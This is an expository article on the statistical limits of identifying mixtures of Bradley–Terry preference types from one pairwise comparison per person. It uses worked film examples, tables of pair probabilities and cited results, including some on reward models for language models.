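# The limits of single pairwise comparisons for identifying mixtures of preference types

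## One comparison per person: the data, the Bradley–Terry model and mixtures

A pairwise comparison is one person's choice between two items, such as two films, two wines or two replies from a chatbot. Psychologists and economists have worked with such choices for about a century, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade either of them. Grades are also hard to compare between people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, imagine a viewer who gives three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who gives the same films 7, 8 and 9. Both viewers put the films in the same order, though their grades look very different.

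People who collect comparisons usually want to know more than how the items rank. They also want to know whether people broadly agree or fall into camps, and how big each camp is. When each person answers only one question, the data often don't contain enough information to determine this, so a better method of analysis doesn't help.

### The data

An investigator has a list of n items, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. She draws many people from a population, assigns each person one pair at random, and records which of the two items they prefer. Because each person answers only once, she cannot learn from the data how one person's answers to different pairs are related, even if she keeps their names.

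Random assignment makes the people who compare A with B and the people who compare C with D fair samples of the same population. If people could choose their own question, lovers of horror films would volunteer to compare two horror films, and the result for that pair would describe only the volunteers. Statistical work on comparisons usually assumes that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to how much people like them, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that real data can violate this assumption.

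The pair probability of item i over item j is the share of the population's answers that favour i over j. The pair table lists these probabilities for all pairs.

Other designs record several comparisons per person. In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah (2014) study one in which the investigator draws a person, picks several pairs at random and records that person's answers together. With only one pair per person, this becomes the design described above, and no two answers are linked. A vote for A over B and a vote for C over D may come from people with quite different tastes, and the data don't show whether they do.

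### The Bradley–Terry model

To say anything about preferences behind the answers, one needs a model of how a person with given preferences chooses. The standard one gives every item i a number θᵢ, its score, and makes the chance of choosing i over j depend on the two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 1/2 at zero, rises towards 1 for large positive numbers and falls towards 0 for large negative ones. Two items with equal scores are therefore equally likely to be chosen, and a wide gap in scores makes the choice nearly certain.

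Suppose films A, B and C have scores of 1.79, 0.69 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1.10, and e^−1.10 is about 0.33, so A beats B with probability 1/(1 + 0.33), or 0.75. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.67 that B beats C and 0.86 that A beats C.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three leaves every probability unchanged. Two films that people adore and two that they can barely sit through will produce the same 0.75 if the gap within each pair is the same, so the scores don't measure how much anyone likes an item in absolute terms. Statisticians fix the numbers by convention, for instance by setting one item's score to 0 or making all the scores add up to 0.

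The model can equivalently be written with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. The films above have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, so A beats B with probability 6/(6 + 2). Odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give 6 to 1 for A over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), a review of the model's justifications, shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model.

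According to the same review, Ernst Zermelo devised the model at the end of the 1920s to rate chess players, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about how people choose from sets of options.

### Mixtures of types

Using one set of scores for a whole population implies that everybody has the same preferences and that all disagreement is due to chance. This is often implausible. Zhang and colleagues again use the example of films, where adults' preferences may well differ from children's. A mixture allows for such differences by dividing the population into K types. People of the same type share the same scores, and type k makes up a fixed proportion wₖ of the population, called its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

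An answer now arises in two steps. The investigator draws a person, who belongs to type k with probability wₖ, and that person then chooses according to the scores of type k. She sees the answer and never the type. The pair probability is therefore a weighted average of what the types would do:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − θⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score that type k gives item i and the sum runs over all K types. With K = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again.

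Suppose 60 per cent of viewers are of the type already described, with strengths 6, 2 and 1 for films A, B and C. The other 40 per cent have strengths 1, 4 and 1, so they like B best and are indifferent between A and C.

| Pair | Type 1 (weight 0.6) | Type 2 (weight 0.4) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| A over C | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

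The data would contain only the last column. No one in this population is nearly indifferent between A and B, even though the column's first entry is 0.53. The column also breaks the multiplication rule, because the odds for A over B and for B over C multiply to about 2.9, while the odds for A over C are 2.5. No single set of scores can produce these three numbers, since averages of Bradley–Terry probabilities do not generally follow a Bradley–Terry model.

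People of the same type share scores but may still answer differently. Two people of type 1 who both compare A and B will disagree with probability 3/8, and the model treats this as the same chance variation that one of them would show if asked the question twice.

Two changes to the description of a mixture leave every pair probability the same. The first is adding a constant to all of one type's scores. Only score gaps within a type are therefore meaningful, and it makes no sense to ask whether type 1 gives film A a higher score than type 2 does. The second is renaming the types, which statisticians call label swapping. It doesn't matter whether the 40 per cent group is called type 1 or type 2, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. A mixture of K types has K! equivalent labellings (two for two types, six for three), which by convention count as one mixture.

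### What it means to be identifiable

An investigator who could question unlimited numbers of people about every pair would know the pair table exactly. The mixture is identifiable if she could then work out the types and their weights, that is, if the distribution of the data determines the mixture uniquely, up to a shift of each type's scores and a relabelling of the types. Two populations that produce the same distribution of data are observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, a dictionary entry for economists, call a model identifiable when no two distinct members of it are observationally equivalent. They also call a single feature identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent populations, so the data may determine some features of a population but not others.

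If a population is known to have only one Bradley–Terry type, an exact pair table is enough to recover its parameters. The logarithm of the odds for i over j is the gap θᵢ − θⱼ, so the table gives every gap, and the convention about the zero point then fixes each θ. According to the survey by Fang and colleagues, the investigator needs to ask only about enough pairs to link all the items together, as A–B and B–C do for three films.

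With several types, the logarithm no longer undoes the formula, because the formula now contains a sum of several σ's. Uniqueness can then fail at some parameter values and hold at others. A model is generically identifiable if the parameter values at which uniqueness fails form a set of measure zero. For example, a line drawn across a square has measure zero, so a point chosen at random in the square has probability zero of landing on it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, argue that generic identifiability is usually enough for data analysis. They consider the classical requirement of uniqueness everywhere too strict, since researchers have for decades made good use of models that fail it.

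A model can have fewer unknowns than known quantities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues recall an example in which each person belongs to one of three hidden classes and answers four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 unknowns, and the frequencies of the 16 possible answer patterns give 15 independent numbers. But the model's possible distributions fill only 13 dimensions, so a typical one comes from infinitely many parameter values.

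Identifiability is defined assuming the distribution is known exactly, so a larger sample cannot fix a lack of it. A larger sample does reduce sampling error. If the true pair probability is one half, the share observed among 100 answers is typically off by about five percentage points, and the share among 10,000 by about half a point. But more answers only improve the estimates of the pair probabilities, so they cannot distinguish two populations whose pair probabilities are the same.

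Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any rule for guessing from the data which of two observationally equivalent populations is the true one must err at least half the time in one of the two cases. Both populations produce the same distribution of data, so the rule picks the first equally often whichever is true. If it picks the first 70 per cent of the time, it errs 30 per cent of the time when the first is true and 70 per cent when the second is. No rule therefore has a lower worst-case error rate than a coin toss.

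### Why the source of disagreement matters

If 60 per cent of answers favour reply A and 40 per cent favour reply B, everyone may mildly prefer A and answer with a good deal of noise, or there may be two groups with stable, opposite preferences. The difference matters when deciding what a service should show its users. In the first case, the minority votes are errors, so it makes sense to correct for them and show A to everyone, and there are no lasting differences that would justify personalising. In the second, showing A to everyone would give two users in five the reply they like less every time, and treating their votes as errors would erase a real preference. Personalising would serve both groups. If the service can show only one reply, averaging the two groups' preferences into one score is defensible, but it involves choosing whose preference gives way, a choice that doesn't arise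 when everyone has the same preference.

The decision depends on a fact about the population that cannot be inferred from the figure of 60 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the data that developers use to train language models, and add that some people may have had no preference and chose only because the form required it. Personalising also requires knowing both that camps exist and which tastes go together, so that a person's choice in one comparison helps to predict the next. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a related family of models, pairwise data alone are not enough to learn which tastes go together.

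Single comparisons determine only the pair table, so two populations with the same table are indistinguishable however many people answer. Opposed camps, identical people who choose noisily, and very different mixtures of Bradley–Terry types can share one table. In general, the data therefore determine neither the types nor how much of the disagreement is between people. The known exception among genuine mixtures is a population assumed to consist of exactly two Bradley–Terry types comparing five or more items. Zhang and colleagues proved that the table then determines both types and their weights, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero.

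## What single comparisons record: one probability per pair

The proof that single comparisons determine only the pair table is short, and it assumes no particular model of how people choose.

### The likelihood argument

The likelihood of a dataset is the probability that a given population would produce exactly those answers. Let z stand for everything about a person that affects their choices, and let pᵢⱼ(z) be the chance that such a person picks item i over item j. That chance is 0 or 1 for someone with firm preferences and in between for someone who wavers. The investigator draws a person at random, asks about i and j, and sees only the answer. Because questions are assigned at random, the probability that the answer is i is the average of pᵢⱼ(z) over the population, which is the pair probability pᵢⱼ.

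Now take many people. They answer independently, so the probability of all their answers together is a product with one factor per person. If wᵢⱼ people chose i over j and wⱼᵢ people chose j over i, the product is

L = c × ∏ pᵢⱼ^(wᵢⱼ) (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(wⱼᵢ),

where ∏ runs over all pairs and c is the probability that the investigator asked these particular questions. Suppose 7 of 10 people preferred A to B and 2 of 5 preferred C to D. The likelihood is then c times p⁷(1 − p)³ for the pair A–B, times q²(1 − q)³ for the pair C–D, where p and q are the two pair probabilities.

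The individual characteristics z no longer appear. If two populations have the same pair table, every possible dataset, whatever its size, is equally probable under both, so no method of analysis can tell them apart. Maximum likelihood, which picks the population that makes the data most probable, cannot choose between them. A Bayesian analyst who initially thinks one is three times as likely as the other will still think so after a million answers.

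The argument still holds if the investigator chooses each new question based on earlier answers, because c then depends on answers she already has but still not on the population. If she also records each person's age, she gets one pair table per age group, and the argument applies within each group.

One probability per pair is not enough to describe the answers when the same person answers two questions. The probability that someone picks i over j and also k over l is the average of pᵢⱼ(z) × pₖₗ(z), and an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. In the two-type film population described earlier, 53 per cent of answers favour A over B and 72 per cent favour B over C. If two different people each answer one question, the probability that the first picks A over B and the second picks B over C is 0.53 × 0.72, or 38.2 per cent. If one person answers both questions,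 the probability of those same answers is 36.4 per cent. The gap between these figures is evidence about the types that single answers never provide.

### Counting rankings against pairs

To see how much a pair table can leave undetermined, suppose that each person always follows a fixed ranking of the items, instead of answering according to the Bradley–Terry model. All disagreement then comes from differences between people's rankings.

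There are n! ways to rank n items, so a population is described by n! shares, one for each ranking. Because the shares add up to 1, n! − 1 of them are free. The pair probability of i over j is the sum of the shares of all rankings that put i above j, so each pair in the table gives one linear equation in the shares.

| Items | Possible rankings | Unknown shares | Pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
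| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 119 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,799 | 45 |

Sprumont (2024), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, studies the same table as the result of secret ballots between two options at a time. He points out that the set of tables that such populations can produce has the full n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. No fixed equation determines one entry from the others, so each pair probability is a separate piece of information, but there are too few of them to identify the mixture.

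A ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair of items, so a group split evenly between them has a probability of one half for every pair. Three items allow three such groups: ABC with CBA, ACB with BCA, and BAC with CAB. Moving people from one group to another while keeping each evenly split changes the population but not the table. Three groups allow two independent moves of this kind, which accounts for the difference between the 5 free parameters of a distribution over rankings and the 3 probabilities in the table.

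Sprumont's own example uses two of these couples. In one population, half the voters rank the options ABC and half CBA. In the other, half rank them ACB and half BCA. Every entry in both tables is one half. Yet a cinema with two screens and three films to choose from should drop B for the first population, where B is nobody's favourite, and C for the second, where half the audience likes B best and nobody likes C best.

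The problem grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items have 1,814,400 pairs of opposite rankings, and an even split between the two rankings in any of these pairs makes every comparison probability one half. Mao and Wu (2020) make the same point with reversed rankings in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, which studies how to recover several rankings from one mixed population, and they credit it to earlier work by Awasthi and colleagues.

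Some tables can come from only one population. If everyone agrees on every pair, each entry is 0 or 1 and only one ranking fits. Sprumont shows that with three items, the population is unique exactly when the table lies on the boundary of the set of possible tables. A table lies on the boundary whenever everyone agrees about at least one pair.

### Two populations with no ranking in common

Every pair is tied in the reversed-rankings example, but the ambiguity can remain even when people agree about most pairs. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, gives a four-item example of this, taken from a 1998 paper by Peter Fishburn.

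| Pair | Half ABCD, half BADC | Half ABDC, half BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 |
| A over D | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 |

No ranking occurs in both populations, so an investigator with unlimited single comparisons could not determine which preference types exist, let alone how many people belong to each.

Suppose A and B are long and short versions of an accurate answer to a question, and C and D are long and short versions of an inaccurate one. Everyone prefers accuracy. In the population of ABCD and BADC, half the people like long answers and half like short ones, whether or not the answer is accurate. In the population of ABDC and BACD, people who want the accurate answer long want the inaccurate one short, and the rest want the opposite. A service that used each user's preferred length for accurate answers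 to predict their preferred length for inaccurate ones would always be right in the first population and always wrong in the second.

Choices from larger sets separate some populations that share a pair table, but not all. With three items, asking people for their favourite of all three would separate Sprumont's two populations. The three pair probabilities and the two free numbers from the three-way choice make five, which equals the number of unknown shares. With four items, even choices from every possible set fail to separate Fishburn's populations. From any set that contains A or B, people choose one of those two, in the same proportions in both populations. The only other set with a real choice is C and D, and the proportions match there too. All the sets together supply 17 free numbers, fewer than the 23 unknown shares.

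Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) prove in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that this failure is general. With four or more items, if every ranking is held by some people, even choices from every possible set do not determine what share of people holds each ranking. They note that an economist faces this problem when she has records of individual purchases but cannot link one shopper's purchases across occasions.

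### Opinions that go together

Fishburn's example does not settle whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D. More generally, Turansick notes that choice data reveal the share who prefer w to x and the share who prefer y to z, but not necessarily the share who hold both preferences. Mao and Wu treat single comparisons as the first moment of a population, like the average of a set of numbers, and pairs of comparisons from the same ranking as the second moment. First moments do not show how preferences are related, just as average height and average weight do not show whether tall people are heavier.

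Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer C to D. Let s be the share who hold both preferences. Then 60 per cent minus s prefer A to B but D to C, and the same share prefer B to A but C to D. The remaining s minus 20 per cent prefer B to A and D to C. No share can be negative, so s is between 20 and 60 per cent.

| Share holding both majority views | Only A over B | Only C over D | Neither |
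|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The middle row shows the case where the two opinions are unrelated. Single answers provide no evidence for it over the other rows, though analysts may be tempted to assume it because 0.6 × 0.6 is easy to calculate.

If s is 60 per cent, everyone who picks A over B also picks C over D, so one answer predicts the other perfectly. If s is 20 per cent, only one in three of them does. Suppose a majority vote settles each question, so that A and C win. When s is 60 per cent, 40 per cent of people lose on both questions and nobody else loses on either. When s is 20 per cent, 80 per cent of people lose on exactly one.

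If a share a of people hold one view and a share b hold another, the share holding both lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. When both shares are at least one half, the distance between the limits is 1 minus the larger share. If two questions each split people evenly, the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, but if both have 95 per cent majorities, it must be between 90 and 95 per cent. The range is widest when people are evenly split, which is also when an investigator has most reason to look for distinct groups.

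The remaining entries in the pair table do not always narrow the range. If everyone ranks both A and B above both C and D, every value of s from 20 to 60 per cent gives the same six pair probabilities. For other tables, the remaining entries can narrow the range, and Sher and colleagues show how to use linear programming to compute bounds on the share of any set of rankings.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

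An investigator could try to identify the shares by assuming that most rankings never occur, but with ten items she would have to rule out all but about one ranking in 79,000 before seeing any data. The table gives 45 equations and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 gives one more, so together they can determine at most 46 unknown shares. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove a related result for discrete choice models in general: as the number of items grows, the fraction of rankings that an identifiable model can allow falls rapidly to zero.

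Assumptions about preferences can help more when the items themselves have structure. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, reviews and extends the main example, in which the items are lotteries over sums of money. Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100, and everyone maximises expected utility, meaning that they weigh the utility of each prize by its probability. If the utility of £0 is 0 and that of £100 is 1, a single number u, the utility of £50, describes each person. Someone choosing between £50 for certain and a chance t of winning £100 takes the £50 if u is greater than t. By asking each person about one value of t, and varying t across people, the investigator learns what share of people have u above each value, and so the whole distribution of u.

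With more prizes, each person has several such numbers, and single comparisons can show which ones go together. Two lotteries can differ in the chances of several prizes at once, so the choice between them depends on a weighted sum of the person's utilities. Single answers to many such questions give the distribution of every weighted sum across the population, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities. Comparisons between films can't do this, because a choice between two films doesn't depend on how someone feels about other films.

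Lin finds that the result is fragile. It still holds in a model that adds one number per person to expected utility to represent their dislike of disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, which gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more, even if people choose from every possible set of lotteries. He concludes that neither having few parameters nor being close to expected utility guarantees uniqueness. Investigators therefore have to prove identifiability separately for each model they use.

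### What training on comparisons recovers

Developers of language models usually store comparisons as triplets of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network scores each reply. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what information about preferences these triplets contain, without assuming anything about how people chose.

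Pukdee and colleagues regard the conditional preference distribution as the fundamental object that comparison data encode, whether the answers came from people or from an automated labeller. It is the pair probability with the prompt held fixed: the frequency of triplets in which the first reply wins, divided by the frequency of all triplets containing that prompt and both replies. If the first reply beats the second in 3 of every 10,000 triplets and loses to it in 2, the value is 0.6. Their framework starts from the distribution of triplets and does not represent the people who answered, so it cannot distinguish two populations that produce the same distribution.

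Pukdee and colleagues also work out when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities exactly. It can whenever, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected replies are produced independently. This condition is likely to fail when someone writes the preferred reply by editing the rejected one. They suggest treating such data as a warning that the model may be wrong.

When no Bradley–Terry table matches the true pair probabilities, training finds the one with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from them, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. This divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and it is zero only if the two are the same.

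In the film population from earlier, the true probabilities are 53.0 per cent for A over B, 72.0 for B over C and 71.4 for A over C, and no set of scores fits all three. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give 51.9, 70.9 and 72.5 per cent. If nobody compares A with C, the scores match the other two pairs exactly and predict 74.4 per cent for A over C. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often people compare each pair as well as on what they prefer.

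Pukdee and colleagues tested this account on synthetic data. They built two sets of pair probabilities that had the same closest Bradley–Terry scores, but only one set followed the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved towards the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted pair probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other. Both errors were still falling at the largest sample, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where they would level off. It does show that two different pair tables can lead to nearly the same scores, so the scores can lose information that the table contains.

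They also found that training needs less data when replies differ widely in score and when the training comparisons cover the kinds of difference that matter in later use. They trained four scoring models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74 per cent for the model trained on HH-RLHF to 82 per cent for the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. The test labels came from another scoring model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Better coverage brings the learned scores closer to their target, but it cannot add information that the pair probabilities leave out.

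Even a perfect fit does not imply that people share one set of preferences. When half of a population holds one ranking and half holds its reverse, every pair probability is one half. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores for all items reproduces these probabilities exactly, but it implies that each person is indifferent between any two items, although everyone has a strict ranking.

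## Populations of Bradley–Terry types that give the same pair probabilities

A population of arbitrary rankings has far more unknowns than a pair table has entries. Bradley–Terry types are simpler, because n − 1 score gaps describe each type completely, but the table often still doesn't determine the types in a population. Counting the unknowns explains some of these cases.

### Counting the unknowns

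A mixture of K Bradley–Terry types over n items has K(n − 1) free score gaps and K − 1 free weights, for a total of Kn − 1 unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities. With two types, there are 5 unknowns and 3 probabilities for three items, and 7 unknowns and 6 probabilities for four items. The probabilities first outnumber the unknowns at five items, where there are 10 probabilities and 9 unknowns.

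If there are more unknowns than pair probabilities, almost every mixture belongs to a continuous family of mixtures with the same table. For example, the population below has the same table as the earlier two-type film population.

| Pair | 40% of viewers (strengths 32.0, 1.69, 1) | 60% of viewers (strengths 1.19, 3.58, 1) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
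| A over C | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The strengths here are rounded; without rounding, the match is exact. In the original population, 60 per cent of viewers like A best, whereas in this one 60 per cent like B best. A cinema that wanted to show the larger group's favourite film could not identify it, even if it asked everyone in the country to compare one pair of films.

For larger sets of items, the count puts a limit on the number of types.

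| Items | Pair probabilities | Largest K the count allows | Unknowns at that K | Unknowns with one more type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 45 | 4 | 39 | 49 |
| 20 | 190 | 9 | 179 | 199 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 4,899 | 4,999 |

With three or more items, the limit on the number of types is (n − 1)/2, rounded down, where n is the number of items. An investigator therefore needs at least 2k + 1 items for k types, and also needs to know how many types there are. If the population might contain 50 types, 100 items are too few.

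A typical mixture can be recovered only if there are at least as many pair probabilities as free parameters, but this condition isn't sufficient, as the hidden-class example from Allman and colleagues showed. Some Bradley–Terry mixtures easily meet it and still cannot be recovered, however many items people compare.

### Two equal camps with opposite preferences

Suppose half the population has scores θ and the other half has scores −θ, so that whatever one half likes, the other dislikes to the same degree. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use this population to prove that single comparisons can fail to identify people's preferences. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, concerns people who compare replies from a language model.

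In this model, every reply has known features, such as how relevant or informative it is. Each person has a vector β of weights on these features, and a reply's score for that person is the weighted sum of its features. People choose between two replies according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists call this a random-coefficient logit model because β varies from person to person. The lemma states that the distribution of β across the population is not identifiable from one comparison per person, even with unlimited people.

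The proof takes one line. Let half the people have the vector β and half have −β, and let Δ be the score gap between two replies for someone with β. For someone with −β the gap is −Δ. Since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the pair probability is

½σ(Δ) + ½σ(−Δ) = ½σ(Δ) + ½(1 − σ(Δ)) = ½.

Δ has disappeared, so every β gives the same table. The table is the same whether everyone chooses at random (β = 0) or each camp chooses its preferred reply 51 or 99 per cent of the time. The argument extends to any number of types, provided each type has an opposite of equal size.

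The lemma shows that some populations cannot be recovered, so the model as a whole is not identifiable. Typical populations may still be recoverable, and Zhang and colleagues proved that they are when two types compare at least five items. Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that binary comparisons are insufficient "regardless of dataset size" is therefore right for balanced camps but too broad if meant to cover every mixture.

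In one simulation, each artificial user had one of three personalities, defined by scores on the five main personality traits, and chose once between two phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each held by 30 per cent of users, and the remaining 40 per cent had the third. The opposites' preferences cancel, so every pair probability equals 0.3 + 0.4σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two phrases' scores for the third personality. The pair probabilities would be the same if the 60 per cent of users with opposite personalities had chosen by flipping a coin.

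Chidambaram and colleagues trained a set of language models with an algorithm that tries to sort users into types. With the best-suited model for each personality, accuracy was 51.5 and 55.0 per cent for the two opposed personalities and 65.1 per cent for the third. Models trained with the users' true personalities reached 76.0, 77.3 and 71.0 per cent. The lemma predicts the low accuracy for the opposed pair, but the models trained on true personalities also had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing information.

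When camps are balanced, pair probabilities also don't show which tastes go together. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) gives an example, which Zhang and colleagues repeat in an appendix for Bradley–Terry types. The 2018 paper uses the multinomial logit model, in which a person chooses from a set of any size with probabilities proportional to the items' strengths. For sets of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

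The example has two equally large types and at least three items. Every item has strength 1 for both types, except items 1 and 2, whose strengths depend on a number t.

| | Item 1, first half of people | Item 2, first half | Item 1, other half | Item 2, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes go together | t | t | 1/t | 1/t |
| Tastes are opposed | t | 1/t | 1/t | t |

When t = 3, item 1 beats item 3 in both rows with probability 0.75 in one half of the population and 0.25 in the other, so the average is one half. Between items 1 and 2, everyone in the top row is indifferent. In the bottom row, one half chooses item 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the average is again one half. If items 1 and 2 are horror films, a person who enjoys one will probably enjoy the other in the top row, but probably won't in the bottom row. Each value of t gives a different pair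 of populations, so there are infinitely many such pairs. Chierichetti and colleagues point out that choices among three items would distinguish the two mixtures.

### When one camp is larger

Zhang and colleagues regard examples like this as special cases that one can reasonably assume away in practice. Two camps are unlikely to be exactly the same size, but camps of unequal size can be nearly as hard to detect.

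Let a share w of people have scores θ and the rest have −θ. If Δ is the gap between two items for the larger camp, the pair probability is

P = wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)(1 − σ(Δ)).

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

P − ½ = (2w − 1)(σ(Δ) − ½).

The pair probabilities in the table therefore favour the larger camp's preferences, but less strongly than that camp does. With w = 0.75, every pair probability is half as far from 0.5 as it would be if everyone belonged to the larger camp. A probability of 0.6 for A over B can come from a camp of 60 per cent who always choose A, a camp of 75 per cent who choose it with probability 0.7, or a whole population that chooses it with probability 0.6.

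One pair can never distinguish these cases, and when preferences are weak, other pairs barely help. For small gaps, σ(Δ) − ½ is approximately Δ/4, so P − ½ is approximately (2w − 1)Δ/4. This depends only on the product of 2w − 1 and the gap, so halving 2w − 1 and doubling every gap gives almost the same table of pair probabilities.

| Gap if everyone agrees | Everyone agrees | 75–25 split, gap twice as large | 60–40 split, gap five times as large |
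|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.9% |

The approximation breaks down for large score gaps because σ flattens out, and this can reveal the camps. Suppose 75% of people score films A, B and C in that order, 25% score them in the reverse order, and neighbouring films are 2 apart in both camps. A then beats B with probability 0.690, and B beats C with the same probability. A single type that fits both probabilities would choose A over C with probability 0.833, since odds multiply along a chain. The true probability is 0.741, and a few hundred answers per pair would be enough to detect the difference.

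If the scores are only 0.2 apart, A is chosen over C 54.93 per cent of the time in the split population and 54.97 per cent of the time under the matching single type. An investigator would need more than 20 million answers per pair for this difference to be twice its standard error.

If she knew that the camps were exact opposites, three films would tell her how large each camp was. Write q for 2P − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when a pair is tied. Because odds multiply along a chain within each camp, the three entries satisfy

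(2w − 1)² = q(AB) × q(BC) × q(AC) / (q(AB) + q(BC) − q(AC)),

as long as no two films are tied. For the 75–25 split with scores 2 apart, the right-hand side is 0.25, so w is 0.75. With equal camps, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the formula gives no answer. With weak preferences both are close to zero, so small sampling errors change the result greatly. And she would need some reason other than the table for believing that the camps are exact opposites. Without that assumption, three films leave five unknowns and three equations.

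### Failures in tables that are not tied

The ambiguity can arise even when two equally large types agree about every item except 1 and 2. Suppose one type gives item 1 strength x and the other gives it strength y, and item 2 has the same two strengths, assigned to the types in either order. If each type gives both items the same strength, everyone prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability one half. If each type gives the items different strengths, the types prefer item 1 with probabilities x/(x + y) and y/(x + y), which also average to one half. The probabilities against other items are the same in both cases, because each is an average over the types and doesn't depend on their order.

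Chierichetti and colleagues use a case of this with x = 2, y = 1 and strength 1 for every other item to show that an investigator must ask about items 1 and 2 together. With single comparisons, even asking about them together is not enough, because the results are the same whether half the population likes both items or one half likes item 1 and the other half likes item 2. In both populations, items 1 and 2 each win 58.3 per cent of comparisons against any other item, and each beats the other half the time. The other items could have any strengths, provided that the two types share them, so the table of pair probabilities can look ordinary.

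When the types differ in size, a table can even leave open whether most people like an item. Chierichetti and colleagues construct two populations in which item 1 has these chances of beating any other item:

| | Two thirds of people | One third of people | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people dislike item 1 | 31% | 98% | 53.3% |
| Most people like item 1 | 80% | 0% | 53.3% |

People are indifferent among all the other items, so comparisons between those items provide no information about the types, and every comparison with item 1 gives the same equation. A table for a hundred items would have 4,950 entries, but only one distinct value would provide information about how the two groups feel about item 1. The entry of 0 per cent requires a strength of zero, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't strictly allow, but Chierichetti and colleagues note that they can easily adjust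 the example to use positive strengths. Their two populations also give the same probabilities for every choice among three items and first differ when people choose from four.

With three types, identification can fail even when answers contain more information than a yes or no. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) studies a model in which each answer gives the size of the person's score gap between two items, not only which one they prefer. Such data would show how the gaps for each pair vary across the population, but a mixture of three equally large types is still not identifiable in general, even without noise.

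Two different populations can give the same pair probabilities for three films. In the first, each third of the people has a different favourite, which they score d points above the other two films. In the second, each third has a different least favourite, which they score d points below the other two. For any pair of films, the score gap in both populations is d for one third of the people, 0 for another third and −d for the rest, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities are the same.

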